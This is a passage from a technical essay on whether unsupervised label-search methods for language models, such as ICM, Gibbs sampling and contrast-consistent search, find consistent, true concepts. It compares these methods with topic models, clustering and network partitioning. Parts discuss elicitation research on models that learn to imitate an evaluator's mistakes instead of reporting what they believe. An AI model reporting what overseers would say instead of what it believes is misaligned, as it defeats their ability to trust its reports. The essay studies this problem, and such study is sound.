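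A run's starting accuracy doesn't predict its final accuracy well either. In the first row, the published standard errors imply a correlation of about 0.36 between the two, so differences in starting accuracy account for only about 13% of the variation in final accuracy. Harder questions and unlucky first answers would both lower the starting accuracy, so neither seems to explain most of that variation.

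The last column of the table makes the method look better than it is. It shows each run's accuracy at its best round, which we can identify only if we have golden labels. Picking the highest of many noisy results also inflates the average. If we toss 100 fair coins 40 times and keep only the round with the most heads, we'll get about 61 heads on average, even though the expected number in any one round is 50. In the bottom row of the table, accuracy rose by less than 3 points from start to finish but by almost 10 from the start to the best round.

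There is also no good fixed time to stop. The best round was number 20 on average, and Qiu and colleagues infer that most of the improvement happens in the first 20 rounds. But 20 is also the midpoint of the run, and the standard deviation of the best round was 15 or 16, when an even spread over all 40 rounds would have given less than 12. Many runs must therefore have peaked near the beginning or the end. The runs that peaked early then got worse or at least never improved again.

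An expanded version of the experiment again used 100 seeds. With 25% of the answers kept, average accuracy across all runs peaked at 45.7% in round 30. Taking each run's best round instead gives an average of 56.2%. On 200 test questions that were never part of the search, accuracy rose from 30.5% to 38.1% by the final round, so the improvement wasn't limited to the questions in the prompt. Choosing each run's best round would have raised test accuracy to 46.6%.

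Qiu and colleagues describe the expanded experiment as having the same setup, but its final accuracy on the searched questions was higher. It was 44.9% instead of 35.6% with 25% of the answers kept, and 40.4% instead of 27.7% with 85% kept. These differences of 9 and 13 points are far too large to come from the choice of seeds, since each average covers 100 runs. Some setting or part of the code had probably changed, and averaging over many seeds doesn't show how much such a change can affect the results.

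Meta reports an accuracy of 44.4% for this model on GSM8K without any search. Qiu and colleagues point out that differences in prompts and grading make the figures hard to compare. Still, the search may mostly be recovering what the model can do with a good prompt.

### Other uses of ICM

Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to moral judgments with four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It labeled at least 81% of a sample of everyday judgments correctly with every model. On a second benchmark, the smallest Llama model improved from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons. On statements about the rights of different social groups, ICM's average error rate was 4.1%, compared with 12.0% for the base models and 9.9% for chat models. Alizadeh and colleagues report one accuracy for each model and task, with no repeated runs. Similar results from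 different models suggest that the method isn't limited to one model, but rerunning any of these searches might still produce different labels.

Mahbub and colleagues say they repeated each search from several random seeds and kept the labeling with the highest score. They don't report how much the scores or labels differed between repeats. The number of repeats is also unclear, because their "num_seed" setting of 8 could mean eight repeats or the eight randomly labeled examples at the start of a run.

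Another of their experiments comes closer to showing how sensitive the labels are. For the three countries where ICM did worst, they fixed one label per fold to its golden value and ran the search again. They compared three ways of choosing which question's label to fix: by ICM's least confident label, by the least confident prediction of a model with examples in its prompt, and at random. The table shows the accuracy of the labels.

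| Country | No fixed labels | ICM's least confident label | Prompted model's least confident prediction | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 84% | 90% | 83% | 77% |
| Indonesia | 82% | 75% | 72% | 81% |
| Nigeria | 77% | 92% | 61% | 79% |

In six of the nine cases, the labels were less accurate with one correct label fixed than without any help. A correct label can't directly lower accuracy, so fixing it must have changed other labels for the worse. These runs aren't strict repeats, because fixing a label changes which labelings the search can choose. But if fixing one correct label can move Nigeria's accuracy to anywhere between 61% and 92%, a new seed might change it a lot too.

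Mahbub and colleagues used the same seed for all of these searches. They conclude that ICM's least confident label is the best one to ask people about, and for Nigeria this choice raised test accuracy by 33 points, to 70%. But with one seed, it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from that choice and how much from a lucky run.

Running more seeds would have taken a long time. One search took 4 to 6 hours, and the four datasets required about 83 searches per model, one for each combination of group and fold, for a total of 330–500 hours. With ten seeds for each search, this would rise to 20 to 30 weeks per model if the searches ran one after another.

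### Accuracy doesn't show which labels changed

None of these five studies reports how often two runs gave the same example the same label. Accuracy limits this agreement only loosely. If two runs each get 75% of True/False labels right, they could agree on anywhere from half of the labels to all of them. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 62.5%. Even at 91% accuracy, two runs could disagree on up to 18% of the labels.

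Some of the missing figures might be available without new searches. Mahbub and colleagues divided their survey questions into four folds and describe labeling three of them at a time, so each question should have labels from three different searches. The sets of questions in those searches only partly overlapped, but comparing the labels would still show which ones depend on the run. The 100 Gibbs runs can't be compared this way because each drew its own 100 questions, and any two runs would have very few in common.

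## Do different runs find different concepts?

Two runs may disagree on many labels because they found different concepts, or because they found the same concept and made different mistakes. Even if they agree, both may have found the wrong concept. Suppose each run's labels match its concept on 90% of the examples, with random mistakes on the rest. The intended concept is factual correctness, and a competing concept, political leaning, is unrelated to it.

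| What the two runs found | Agreement between them | Accuracy of each run |
|---|---|---|
| Both found correctness | 82% | 90% and 90% |
| One found correctness, the other political leaning | 50% | 90% and 50% |
| Both found political leaning | 82% | 50% and 50% |

Someone without golden labels sees only the agreement, which is the same in the first and last rows.

Real concepts often overlap, which makes the middle row harder to recognize. If two concepts give the same label to 80% of the examples, runs that follow different concepts will agree on 69%. But two runs would also agree on 69% if both followed a single concept on 81% of the examples. More runs could distinguish these explanations. With two concepts, the runs should form two groups, with 82% agreement inside each group and 69% between them. With one, every pair should agree about equally often.

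The ICM and Gibbs studies don't compare labels between runs, so the most direct evidence comes from contrast-consistent search (CCS), the older method that looks for a direction in a model's activations.

### What contrast-consistent search can find

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed CCS as a way to find out what a model knows without using labels. The program takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and records the model's activations for each. It then trains a *probe*, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability that the answer is true. If $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" copy and $p^-$ the probability for the "No" copy, training minimizes the average of

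$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalizes giving both copies a probability of about 0.5. The method relies on the idea that truth has this structure and few other features in a language model do.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe for any feature that splits the questions into two groups can reach the lowest possible loss. The feature can be irrelevant, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. If the probe gives the "Yes" copy of each even question a probability of 1 and the "No" copy 0, and does the reverse for odd questions, both terms of the loss are zero. N questions can be split in 2^N ways, and each split has a probe with zero loss.

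Farquhar and colleagues proved a similar result for imperfect probes. If a probe gives the two copies 0.9 and 0.2, replacing these with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer. The first term of the loss stays at 0.01, while the second falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because the original formula favors low probabilities for no good reason. They use a corrected version that treats high and low probabilities alike. With it, reversing the answers to any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged.

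The proofs don't show that training will find such probes. A CCS probe can use only features it can read from the activations with a weighted sum, and the number of letters may not be one of them. But the loss gives no reason to expect the probe to find truth rather than another feature it can read. Fabien Roger, later a co-author of the ICM paper, showed in 2023 that even the probe for truth isn't unique. According to Farquhar and colleagues, he built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy.

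On its own, ICM's consistency rule has the same weakness, since all four labelings of the claims about lying and code satisfy its strict version. Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer to this critique. It rules out most arbitrary labelings, because a model can't predict labels chosen by coin flip. But a model that can recognize political leaning can also predict labels that follow it.

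There is also some doubt about how much mutual predictability adds. The mentor who had become skeptical of it tried a probe version, which searched for consistent labels that a probe could predict from each other. This version worked very well on simple datasets, but follow-up work found that CCS did about as well.

### Fifty seeds, one or two concepts

Farquhar and colleagues trained each kind of probe with 50 seeds. For CCS, the seed changed only the probe's starting values, so any difference between runs on the same prompts is due to path dependence.

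They first had the methods classify film reviews as positive or negative, using activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts this worked well. They then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The CCS results split into two clusters, and in one of them the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. The other probes didn't find the words, but they don't seem to have found the sentiment either.

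Real datasets are unlikely to contain such an odd feature, so the next experiment added the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert and said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. CCS now mostly predicted Alice's opinion, and its results no longer split into clusters, so repeating the search would have made the wrong labels look reliable.

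In a third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text, and half of the texts were about companies. The prompt included examples in which Alice answered correctly except on companies, where she always gave the wrong topic because she disliked capitalism. On the company texts, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, while the rest formed a more accurate cluster. Because the probes did relatively well on the other texts, two probes from different clusters would agree on most of those and disagree on most of the company texts, so they would agree on roughly 50% overall. This is the clearest published case of different seeds leading to different concepts, although it involves probes rather than a search over labels.

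Two simpler methods, PCA and k-means, did much better on the company texts. PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, and k-means groups them by similarity. But in the other experiments, both picked up the random words and Alice's stated opinion. CCS and PCA also agreed more often than two unrelated methods of the same accuracy would. Although they work on different principles, both can pick up the same feature if it stands out in the activations, so their agreement isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

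It can also be hard to tell which concept a labeling follows, because more than one can fit the same labels. The labels in the second experiment fit Alice's opinion, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may instead have detected whether her sentiment word matched the one at the end of the prompt.

Research on images suggests that one dataset can support many learnable labelings. *Task Discovery* (Atanov et al., 2022) searched for ways to split a set of images into two groups that neural networks would learn consistently. To score a split, it trained two networks on the same labeled images from different random starting weights, then measured how often they gave new images the same label. The search found many high-scoring splits that differed from each other. The networks were given labels, which makes this a different task from inferring a concept without them, but the result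 means that the categories people use aren't the only ones networks can learn consistently.

### When another feature is more salient

Canavan and colleagues tested newer methods on datasets with a competing feature. The method most similar to ICM was *bootstrapped prompting*, in which the model's predictions become examples in the prompts for the next round. They also tested CCS, PCA and probes trained on an easier task with known answers. They didn't test ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes a model.

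The first experiments used math problems from GSM8K, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to judge which solution was more correct. The researchers added one feature at a time to a randomly chosen solution, so the feature gave no information about which solution was right.

| Added feature | What changed | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
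|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt says that a professor gave the same answer as the chosen solution | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | The chosen solution has extra exclamation points, question marks and periods | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | The chosen solution is in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer lowered accuracy the most because it is the most salient of the three features. A drop of this size could occur even if only some of a method's labels switched from tracking correctness to tracking the professor's opinion. Suppose the labels were 80% accurate before. If a third of them then followed the professor, who is right half of the time, accuracy would fall to 70%. A labeling can therefore mix two concepts, and some of what looks like random error may come from the second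 one.

The next experiments use naturally occurring features. LIAR is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with unrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched political leaning better than correctness. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, the labels from all but one type of method still matched political leaning better.

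Civil Comments contains comments from news sites. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the labels from almost every method matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, which had failed on LIAR. A method that works on one dataset may therefore fail on another, and a user without golden labels has no easy way to tell whether it has failed.

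These results show that ordinary words in the prompt don't always lead a search to the intended concept. In the four claims about lying and code, the usual meanings of "True" and "False" favor the upright labeling over the inverted one. But the LIAR prompt also named the intended concept in plain English, and that wasn't enough to lead the search to it.

A competing feature can also come from the mix of examples. In another experiment, Canavan and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mix of math solutions and political opinions that have no correct answer. Ideally, a method would be confident about the math and unsure about the politics. In the accompanying blog post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues explain that some methods learned to tell math from politics instead. Bootstrapped prompting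 did well on the math but labeled all the politically liberal answers correct. That labeling is coherent, and a model could easily predict each label from the others.

Rare problems pose a similar difficulty. The researchers tested the methods on detecting malicious sequences of computer commands, since most real sequences are harmless. The unsupervised methods did poorly even with equal numbers of safe and malicious sequences, partly because of salient features such as length. They often did worse when 99% or all of the training sequences were safe. The intended concept hardly varies in such a dataset, so most differences between examples are unrelated to it.

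### Combining many probes

Canavan and colleagues hoped that if the most salient concept was wrong, one of the less salient ones would be right. They combined 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or the main directions found by PCA. In *consensus weighting*, they added the probes one at a time. If a new probe's answers matched the current group's on more than half of the training examples, they added it unchanged. Otherwise they reversed its answers first, so that the probes wouldn't cancel each other out. Another version gave more weight to probes that were accurate on an easy dataset with known answers.

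The ensembles of PCA probes were the exception on LIAR, where their labels didn't follow political leaning more closely than correctness. On Civil Comments, they failed to avoid the competing feature. Rescaling the probes so that none would dominate the ensemble made the results worse on the math problems with the professor's opinion.

Combining many weak predictors can make the problem worse. Suppose each probe labels a statement True with a probability of 50%, plus 5 points if the statement is left-wing or minus 5 if it is right-wing, and plus 2 points if it is correct or minus 2 if it is incorrect. A single probe then matches political leaning 55% of the time and correctness 52% of the time. A left-wing, incorrect statement gets a True vote from 53% of the probes, and a right-wing, correct one gets a True vote from 47%. If enough probes vote independently, the majority follows political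 leaning on every statement. The match with leaning rises from 55% to 100%, while the match with correctness falls from 52% to 50%.

The same arithmetic would apply to a majority vote over repeated label searches. Voting removes the mistakes that differ between runs, but it strengthens whatever bias the runs share.

### What label searches have settled on

Wen and colleagues found that ICM did no better than guessing on the poem task, where the model had no indication that it should prefer poems that mention the sun. The labels may have followed some ordinary idea of a good poem, unrelated to the sun, or they may have been close to random. Repeated runs would agree often in the first case and only about half the time in the second, but Wen and colleagues report only the accuracy.

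One person who replicated ICM asked the model, every 100 calls, to explain how it was dividing the examples. On TruthfulQA, it described one group as factually correct, scientifically supported or carefully qualified, and the other as myths, misconceptions and oversimplifications. On a set of everyday moral dilemmas, the explanations settled about halfway through the run. One group stood for restraint, self-care and keeping to principles, and the other for assertiveness, duty and taking risks for a moral end. The replicator compared this to PCA because the search seemed to have found a major way in which the examples differed.

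Sorting dilemmas by restraint versus assertiveness is reasonable, but it isn't the same as sorting them by right versus wrong. Someone who wanted moral judgments and looked only at the score could mistake the first for the second. This result was reported informally in a forum comment, with no information on whether another seed gave the same division. A model's explanation of its labels may also differ from what determined them.

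The explanation for TruthfulQA combines truth with cautious wording. "It depends on your current location" was in the first group, and "All lawyers are liars" was in the second. If true answers in a dataset tend to be cautious and false ones sweeping, labels based on wording can be quite accurate. Two runs could then label by different concepts, one by truth and the other by wording, and still agree on most examples. The difference would matter if someone trained a model on the labels and then gave it confident truths or cautiously worded falsehoods.

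Gibbs sampling can settle on a style. Qiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 16 questions, 12 about science and 4 from people in emotional situations, and redrew the answers over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, which hardly changed. By the end, the answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "a sacred invitation".

In the Curie-Weiss model without bias, the majority among the starting labels usually decides where a run ends. In this experiment, a style found in a quarter of the starting answers spread to the rest, so the model must have had a bias towards it, at least once some examples were in the prompt. Qiu and colleagues say they picked a setup that showed the effect especially clearly, and that two others gave similar but less consistent results. They measured style, not correctness, so the experiment doesn't show that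 the answers became less accurate.

### Can the score choose the right concept?

If two labelings have the same score, for example an upright one and an inverted one, then which one a run returns must depend on something else, such as the starting labels, the visiting order or a rule for breaking ties.

This argument applies fully to the CCS loss, which has many exact ties. Exact ties should be rare in label search, because small differences add up over many labels. Suppose a model gives each label in one labeling of 2,560 claims a probability of 0.900 given the earlier labels, and each label in a competing labeling 0.899. The first labeling as a whole is then 17 times as probable. If the labelings were scored by mutual predictability with an α of 50, the same difference in probabilities would make the first labeling's ICM score about 142 points higher.

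The difference is only 0.0016 bits per label, though, which may not mean much. In the experiment with sequences of zeros and ones, a model lost up to 0.020 bits per prediction because it saw the sequence in a single order. If a new prompt order helped the lower-ranked labeling by even a tenth of that per label, the ranking would reverse, so the two labelings are practically tied.

Qiu and colleagues reply to a broader version of the objection, that a search for coherence could find any consistent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They argue that the pretrained model already rules out most of these because it has learned a great deal about the world from its training text, so a labeling that contradicts this knowledge starts with much lower coherence. They leave open whether this is enough to determine a unique answer.

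One of their experiments supports the reply. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to groups of about five related math problems, along with deceptive solutions that were wrong but convincing. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions a higher probability when it scored each solution separately. But the honest solutions in a group helped more to predict each other. Apparently, true solutions to related problems support each other in a way that separate lies don't, even when the model is too weak to follow the mathematics.

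Alice's opinions are a harder test than a set of lies that GPT-5 made up one by one, because no shared idea connects the lies. Farquhar and colleagues argue that we should expect language models to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, since this helps to predict what they write. Such beliefs can be wrong and still be consistent with each other. Once a prompt contains enough labels that follow such a view, a good model should be able to predict the rest.

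A labeling that contradicts the model's knowledge loses coherence in its first few labels, as in the larger version of the four claims about lying and code, but this loss barely affects mutual predictability. The reply is therefore stronger for coherence than for ICM's score. Even when coherence is the score, a run that has already settled on the wrong labeling may take far too long to leave it.

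The reply also has little to do with what happened on LIAR. Labels that follow political leaning answer a different question from the one in the prompt, but they don't contradict anything the model has learned, and the model may be right about which statements are left-wing. More factual knowledge wouldn't make this labeling less coherent, and better knowledge of politics might make it more coherent.

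Qiu and colleagues require the model to give the true labeling a higher log probability than the average for labelings drawn at random from the model. Otherwise, they write, the search may end at a coherent falsehood. But the true labeling can meet this condition and still be less probable than another labeling. Suppose a model gives a coherent falsehood a probability of 0.5, the truth 0.3, and each of 200 other labelings 0.001. The average log probability (base 2) is about −3.0, and the truth is well above it at −1.7. A perfect search would still return the falsehood, and Gibbs sampling at β = 4 would spend 89% of a very long run there.

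Their accuracy guarantee isn't much help either, because it covers a method that also uses labeled examples from the task. With 2,560 claims and an average probability of 0.9 for each correct label, the formula gives no guarantee with fewer than about 1,560 labeled examples, and label search uses none. Qiu and colleagues argue that the text the model learned from can serve the same purpose as labeled examples, but they present this as a conjecture with a heuristic argument.

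They also point to history, where people recognized that ideologies such as the defense of slavery were wrong because they conflicted with new observations and ideas. That is a good argument for adding new kinds of examples to a dataset, but it doesn't apply to a search with a fixed dataset and model, where no new observations arrive. If all the statements in LIAR fit a political reading, running the search longer won't add a statement that conflicts with it.

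### An impossibility result and its assumptions

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about training an AI system to report what it believes. In their example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct by training on an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and they give different answers only on code with mistakes too subtle for the engineer to notice.

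According to the theorem, such training may produce a model that imitates the evaluator. The theorem assumes that the training method doesn't favor one model over another that does equally well in training, and that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. It doesn't establish how likely this outcome is.

Label search doesn't fit these assumptions well, because no evaluator gives feedback during the search and the pretrained model makes some concepts much easier to find than others. So the theorem doesn't prove that ICM or Gibbs sampling can't find the truth. But if two concepts give the same labels to every example in a dataset, we still can't tell from those labels which one a model will follow on new examples.

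The theorem's setting is closer to fine-tuning a model on the labels afterwards. The labels then take the engineer's place, and their mistakes are unlikely to be purely random. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every model that is optimal by the evaluator's standard will imitate the evaluator. Real models are never perfectly optimal, but they can learn a pattern like political leaning. A model trained on labels that follow political leaning would probably learn to judge it too. If every seed had produced the same labels, training on labels from a different run wouldn't help.

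## What have topic models, clustering and network partitioning shown about unstable labels?

Researchers in topic modeling, clustering and network partitioning chose labelings by score long before large language models existed. They also compared the labelings from repeated runs directly, which the studies of ICM and Gibbs sampling did not do.

| Problem | What gets a label | Score | Typical search |
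|---|---|---|---|
| Topic models | Each word in each document | Probability of the text under the model | Gibbs sampling from random topics |
| Network partitioning | Each node in a network | Modularity, which rewards groups with many internal links | Simulated annealing or a greedy method |
| k-means clustering | Each data point | Average squared distance to the nearest of k centers (lower is better) | Repeated small improvements from random centers |

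In topic models, clustering and network partitioning, the labels are only numbers, so swapping "group 1" and "group 2" throughout doesn't change the result. Researchers therefore compare the groupings, for instance by counting the pairs of items that one run puts together and another separates. By that measure, the upright and inverted labelings of the four claims about lying and code are identical, so a user of label search has to compare the labels themselves.

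### Topic models that change between runs

The standard topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. *Identifying biological concepts from a protein-related corpus with a probabilistic topic model* describes how to fit it by Gibbs sampling, starting with a random topic for every word in every document. *Detecting Hotspot Information Using Multi-Attribute Based Topic Model* gives the redraw formula for a variant of the model. In the standard version, the probability of topic $k$ for word $w$ in document $d$ is proportional to

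$$\frac{n_{k,w} + b}{n_k + Vb} \times (n_{d,k} + a)$$

Here $n_{k,w}$ is the number of times the word has topic $k$ in the whole collection, $n_k$ is the number of words with that topic, $n_{d,k}$ is the number of words in this document with that topic, and $V$ is the number of different words. The constants $a$ and $b$ keep every topic's probability above zero.

Suppose two topics have 1,000 words each, and "bank" is assigned to the first topic 30 times and to the second 10 times. In a document with ten words from each topic, the next "bank" has about a 75% chance of being assigned to the first topic. If it is, the first topic's counts rise and that topic becomes more likely to be drawn again, much as a color does in the Pólya urn.

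Agrawal, Fu and Menzies (*What is Wrong with Topic Modeling?*, 2016) ran LDA twice on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and shuffled the posts before each run. For each of 40 topics from the first run, they took the top nine words and found the closest match in the second. Only three topics had a match with the same nine words. They write that 25 of the 40 had an overlap of 55% or less, though their table shows 21. The topic they named "Visual Studio", after a programming tool, shared just two of its nine words with its closest match.

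They also ran LDA in batches of ten and measured how many runs contained a topic with the same top words. With default settings, agreement fell most sharply when topics had to match on more than five words, yet the usual advice is to report ten. The instability appeared with both Gibbs sampling and variational inference, which improves an approximate solution step by step.

Each run had a new seed as well as a new order, so we can't tell from these results how much the order mattered by itself. Fixing the seed might not separate the two effects, because if the program draws the starting topics as it reads the documents, shuffling them changes which word gets which starting topic. But LDA's score ignores the order of the documents, so shuffling them can't have changed the search's objective.

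The amount of disagreement also depends on what researchers compare. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) notes that two models can have different-looking topics but relate the documents to each other in the same way. It compares those relations instead of top words, and reports that the seed mattered most with 5 topics and least with 200. Newer topic models that cluster documents can also be unstable. *TriTopic* (2026), which promotes a rival method, reports that standard implementations often reach an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

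### Is the score or the search at fault?

*A high-reproducibility and high-accuracy method for automated topic classification* (Lancichinetti, Sirer and colleagues, 2014) gives a toy example in which every document is entirely in English, French or Spanish, and the languages share no words. A program that looks for three topics should find the three languages, but it could instead split English into two made-up dialects and merge French with Spanish.

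Merging French and Spanish into one topic lowers the log probability of a ten-word document in either language by about 6.9, because the merged topic spreads its probability over twice as many words. Splitting English into two topics raises the log probability of each English document by 0.3 to 0.5, because the extra topic can fit chance variation. If each language has 20 words and more than about 94% of the documents are in English, the total gain exceeds the total loss, and the wrong topics score better in two common versions of the model.

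With longer documents, the right topics have the highest probability, but if each language has 1,000 words, there are around 10^300 wrong models of this kind. If a tenth of the documents are in French or Spanish, the log probability of such a model is only about 1% worse than the right model's.

That 1% difference is large for a sampler. With 1,000 documents of 100 words each, it is about 6,900 in log probability. A Gibbs sampler that had run long enough would almost never be at the wrong topics, so a run that ends there is a failed search.

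Lancichinetti and colleagues then used real text, the titles and abstracts of 23,838 papers from six journals in different fields. Standard LDA, fitted by variational inference, estimated that there were 20 to 30 topics, and its runs were only 55% similar. When they set the number of topics to six, similarity between runs and accuracy both rose to 70%, but LDA still merged small journals. Starting LDA from groups of words that often appeared together made similarity and accuracy almost perfect. The score was also slightly better at the same effective number of topics, so the original runs had missed better solutions.

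### Runs that agree with each other but not with the truth

In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) tested whether repeatable topics are correct. They generated artificial documents from ten known topics, so they could compare each result with the true topics as well as with other runs. They used five kinds of topic, ranging from topics with no words in common to topics that overlapped heavily. For each kind, they generated 50 collections of 1,000 documents and fitted LDA to each collection 50 times by Gibbs sampling.

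Their *instability* measure starts from similarity scores between 0 and 1. For each collection, they calculated the mean $\bar m$ and variance $v$ of these scores and then

$$\sqrt{(1 - \bar m)^2 + v^2}$$

and averaged the results over the 50 collections. Zero means that every comparison found a perfect match. The variance has very little influence on the result. If the mean similarity is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the instability is 0.3002, compared with 0.3 if the scores don't vary at all. In practice the measure is close to one minus the average similarity.

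They used the same measure to compare the runs with each other and with the true topics. When they compared complete word probabilities, the runs were much closer to each other than to the true topics for all five kinds of topic. When they compared only the top ten words, this difference was still clear for three of the five, including the most heavily overlapping topics.

When topics were completely separate, a run's top ten words matched the truth at least as well as they matched other runs. This exception is hard to interpret because all 100 words in such a topic were supposed to be equally likely, so there was no true top ten.

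Even a perfect search would leave some of the gap between repeatability and accuracy. Each collection had about 200,000 words, so each of the 1,000 different words appeared about 200 times on average, and chance alone would typically move that count by about 7%. All 50 fits of a collection learned from the same counts, so they shared the same chance variation. Label search runs on the same examples also share any accidental patterns in them, and rerunning with new seeds can't reveal those patterns.

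Repeatability still gave some information about the right number of topics. When Magsarjav and colleagues varied the number of topics from 5 to 20, instability usually dipped or leveled off near the true number, ten. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts from 20 discussion groups, the top words were most repeatable at around 20 topics. The signal was weakest for the most heavily overlapping topics, where a user would most need it.

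### Networks with many nearly best partitions

Modularity, the most popular score for dividing a network into groups, compares the links inside each group with the number expected by chance:

$$Q = \sum_i \left[\frac{e_i}{m} - \left(\frac{d_i}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

For group $i$, $e_i$ is the number of links inside the group and $d_i$ is the total number of links its nodes have, counting internal links twice. The network has $m$ links. The squared term is the share of links that would be expected to fall inside the group if links were placed at random but every node kept its number of links.

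*The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) describes a ring of 24 small clusters. Each cluster has five nodes, all linked to each other, and a single link joins it to the next cluster. The obvious partition has 24 groups and a modularity of 0.8674. Merging neighboring clusters into 12 pairs raises the modularity to 0.8712, so the highest-scoring partition is one that most people would consider wrong.

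The two ways of pairing every cluster with a neighbor around the ring have exactly the same score. If clusters can also stand alone, there are 103,682 possible partitions, all scoring between 0.8674 and 0.8712.

Good and colleagues show that this is a general problem. In a network of $k$ equally large groups with few links between them, merging two groups lowers modularity by at most $2/k^2$, which is 0.005 for 20 groups. If the network is connected, there are at least $2^{k-1}$ ways to combine its groups, or 524,288 for 20 groups. If every group has links to every other, 20 groups can be combined in about 52 trillion ways. The best partition gets harder to find as the number of clear-cut groups grows.

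Simulated annealing has trouble with these near-ties at any temperature. Merging two neighboring clusters in the ring raises modularity by about 0.0003, but a program that moves one node at a time must first break up a cluster, which lowers modularity by about 0.02. At a temperature of 0.0003, low enough for the gain to matter, the chance of accepting all the losses is less than 10^-28 per attempt. The program could easily merge the clusters at a temperature of 0.02, but the merged pair would then be only about 1.016 times as likely as the separate clusters.

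At a temperature of 0.0003, even a perfect sampler would be at one of the two best partitions less than 0.2% of the time, because so many others are nearly as good. So an annealing run usually ends at a good partition, but which one depends largely on chance.

Good and colleagues also used moves that merge or split whole groups, which can skip the lower-scoring groupings in between. They warn that the choice of moves can affect which local optima a search finds. ICM's repair step can change two linked examples together, but ICM has no move that flips a larger block of labels.

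Near-ties would matter less if the partitions differed only in minor details. To test this, Good and colleagues used annealing to find high-scoring partitions of the 482-node, 1,223-link metabolic network of the bacterium that causes syphilis. In each partition, they kept the nine largest groups and merged the rest into one. This reduced the average difference between partitions by only 0.05%, compared with 13% in a random network whose nodes had the same numbers of links. The two largest groups accounted for almost half of the difference.

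Some methods make the results look more consistent than they are. The Louvain method, a fast greedy algorithm, found partitions whose average group density had a standard deviation of 0.095, compared with 0.223 for annealing on the same network. Someone who had used only Louvain would have seen less than half the variation. An algorithm that always returns the same partition shows none of the alternatives.

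*Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return an Optimal Partition* (2023) compared eight common algorithms with an exact method on 80 networks. On average, the algorithms found a best partition for only 19.4% of the networks, and many partitions that scored nearly as high as the best were very different from any best partition. A follow-up, *Analyzing Modularity Maximization in Approximation, Heuristic, and Graph Neural Network Algorithms* (2023), found the same pattern regardless of which algorithm produced the partition.

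Riolo and Newman (2019) are more optimistic in *Consistency of community structure in complex networks*. They found that a network's competing partitions are mostly different arrangements of the same "building blocks", groups of nodes that usually stay together. In the ring, the blocks are the 24 clusters, which every good partition leaves intact. Two partitions can therefore look very different even though they contain the same blocks. Arthur (2024), in *Exploring Network Structure with the Density of States*, looks for these blocks by sampling partitions that score within 1% of the best.

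### What stability means in clustering

Many people choose the number of clusters by clustering several random samples of the data and picking the number for which the results agree most. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) studied algorithms that always find the best-scoring clustering of their sample. They proved that if only one clustering has the best score for the whole population, the results come to agree perfectly as the samples grow, whether or not that clustering is correct.

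The proof has three steps:

1. With enough data, the clustering of a sample almost certainly has nearly the best possible score for the whole population.
2. If the best clustering is unique, any clustering with nearly the best score must be similar to it.
3. Two samples therefore give clusterings that are both close to the same one, so they are also close to each other.

None of these steps requires the best-scoring clustering to be correct. An algorithm that puts everything in a single cluster is perfectly stable, and so is a label search that always returns the same degenerate labeling.

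Their definition of a unique best clustering includes the condition from the second step, that clusterings with nearly equal scores are similar. The metabolic network shows that real data can fall far short of this condition at any realistic precision. In that case, a theorem about unlimited data gives little reason to expect stable results in practice.

Ben-David and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which several clusterings tie, and proved that certain symmetries in the data make the results unstable. In one of their examples, half of the data is spread evenly between 0 and 4 on a line and the other half between 12 and 16. If k-means is asked for three clusters, it has to split one of these two clear clusters. Either split gives the same score because the two results are mirror images, so chance differences between samples determine which cluster is split. Half of all pairs of samples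 lead to splits of different clusters, however large the samples are, and the two resulting clusterings disagree on a quarter of all pairs of points.

Now suppose the left cluster has 49% of the data and the right one 51%. Splitting the right cluster is then slightly better, so k-means always splits it when there is enough data. The results are perfectly stable, even though three is still the wrong number of clusters.

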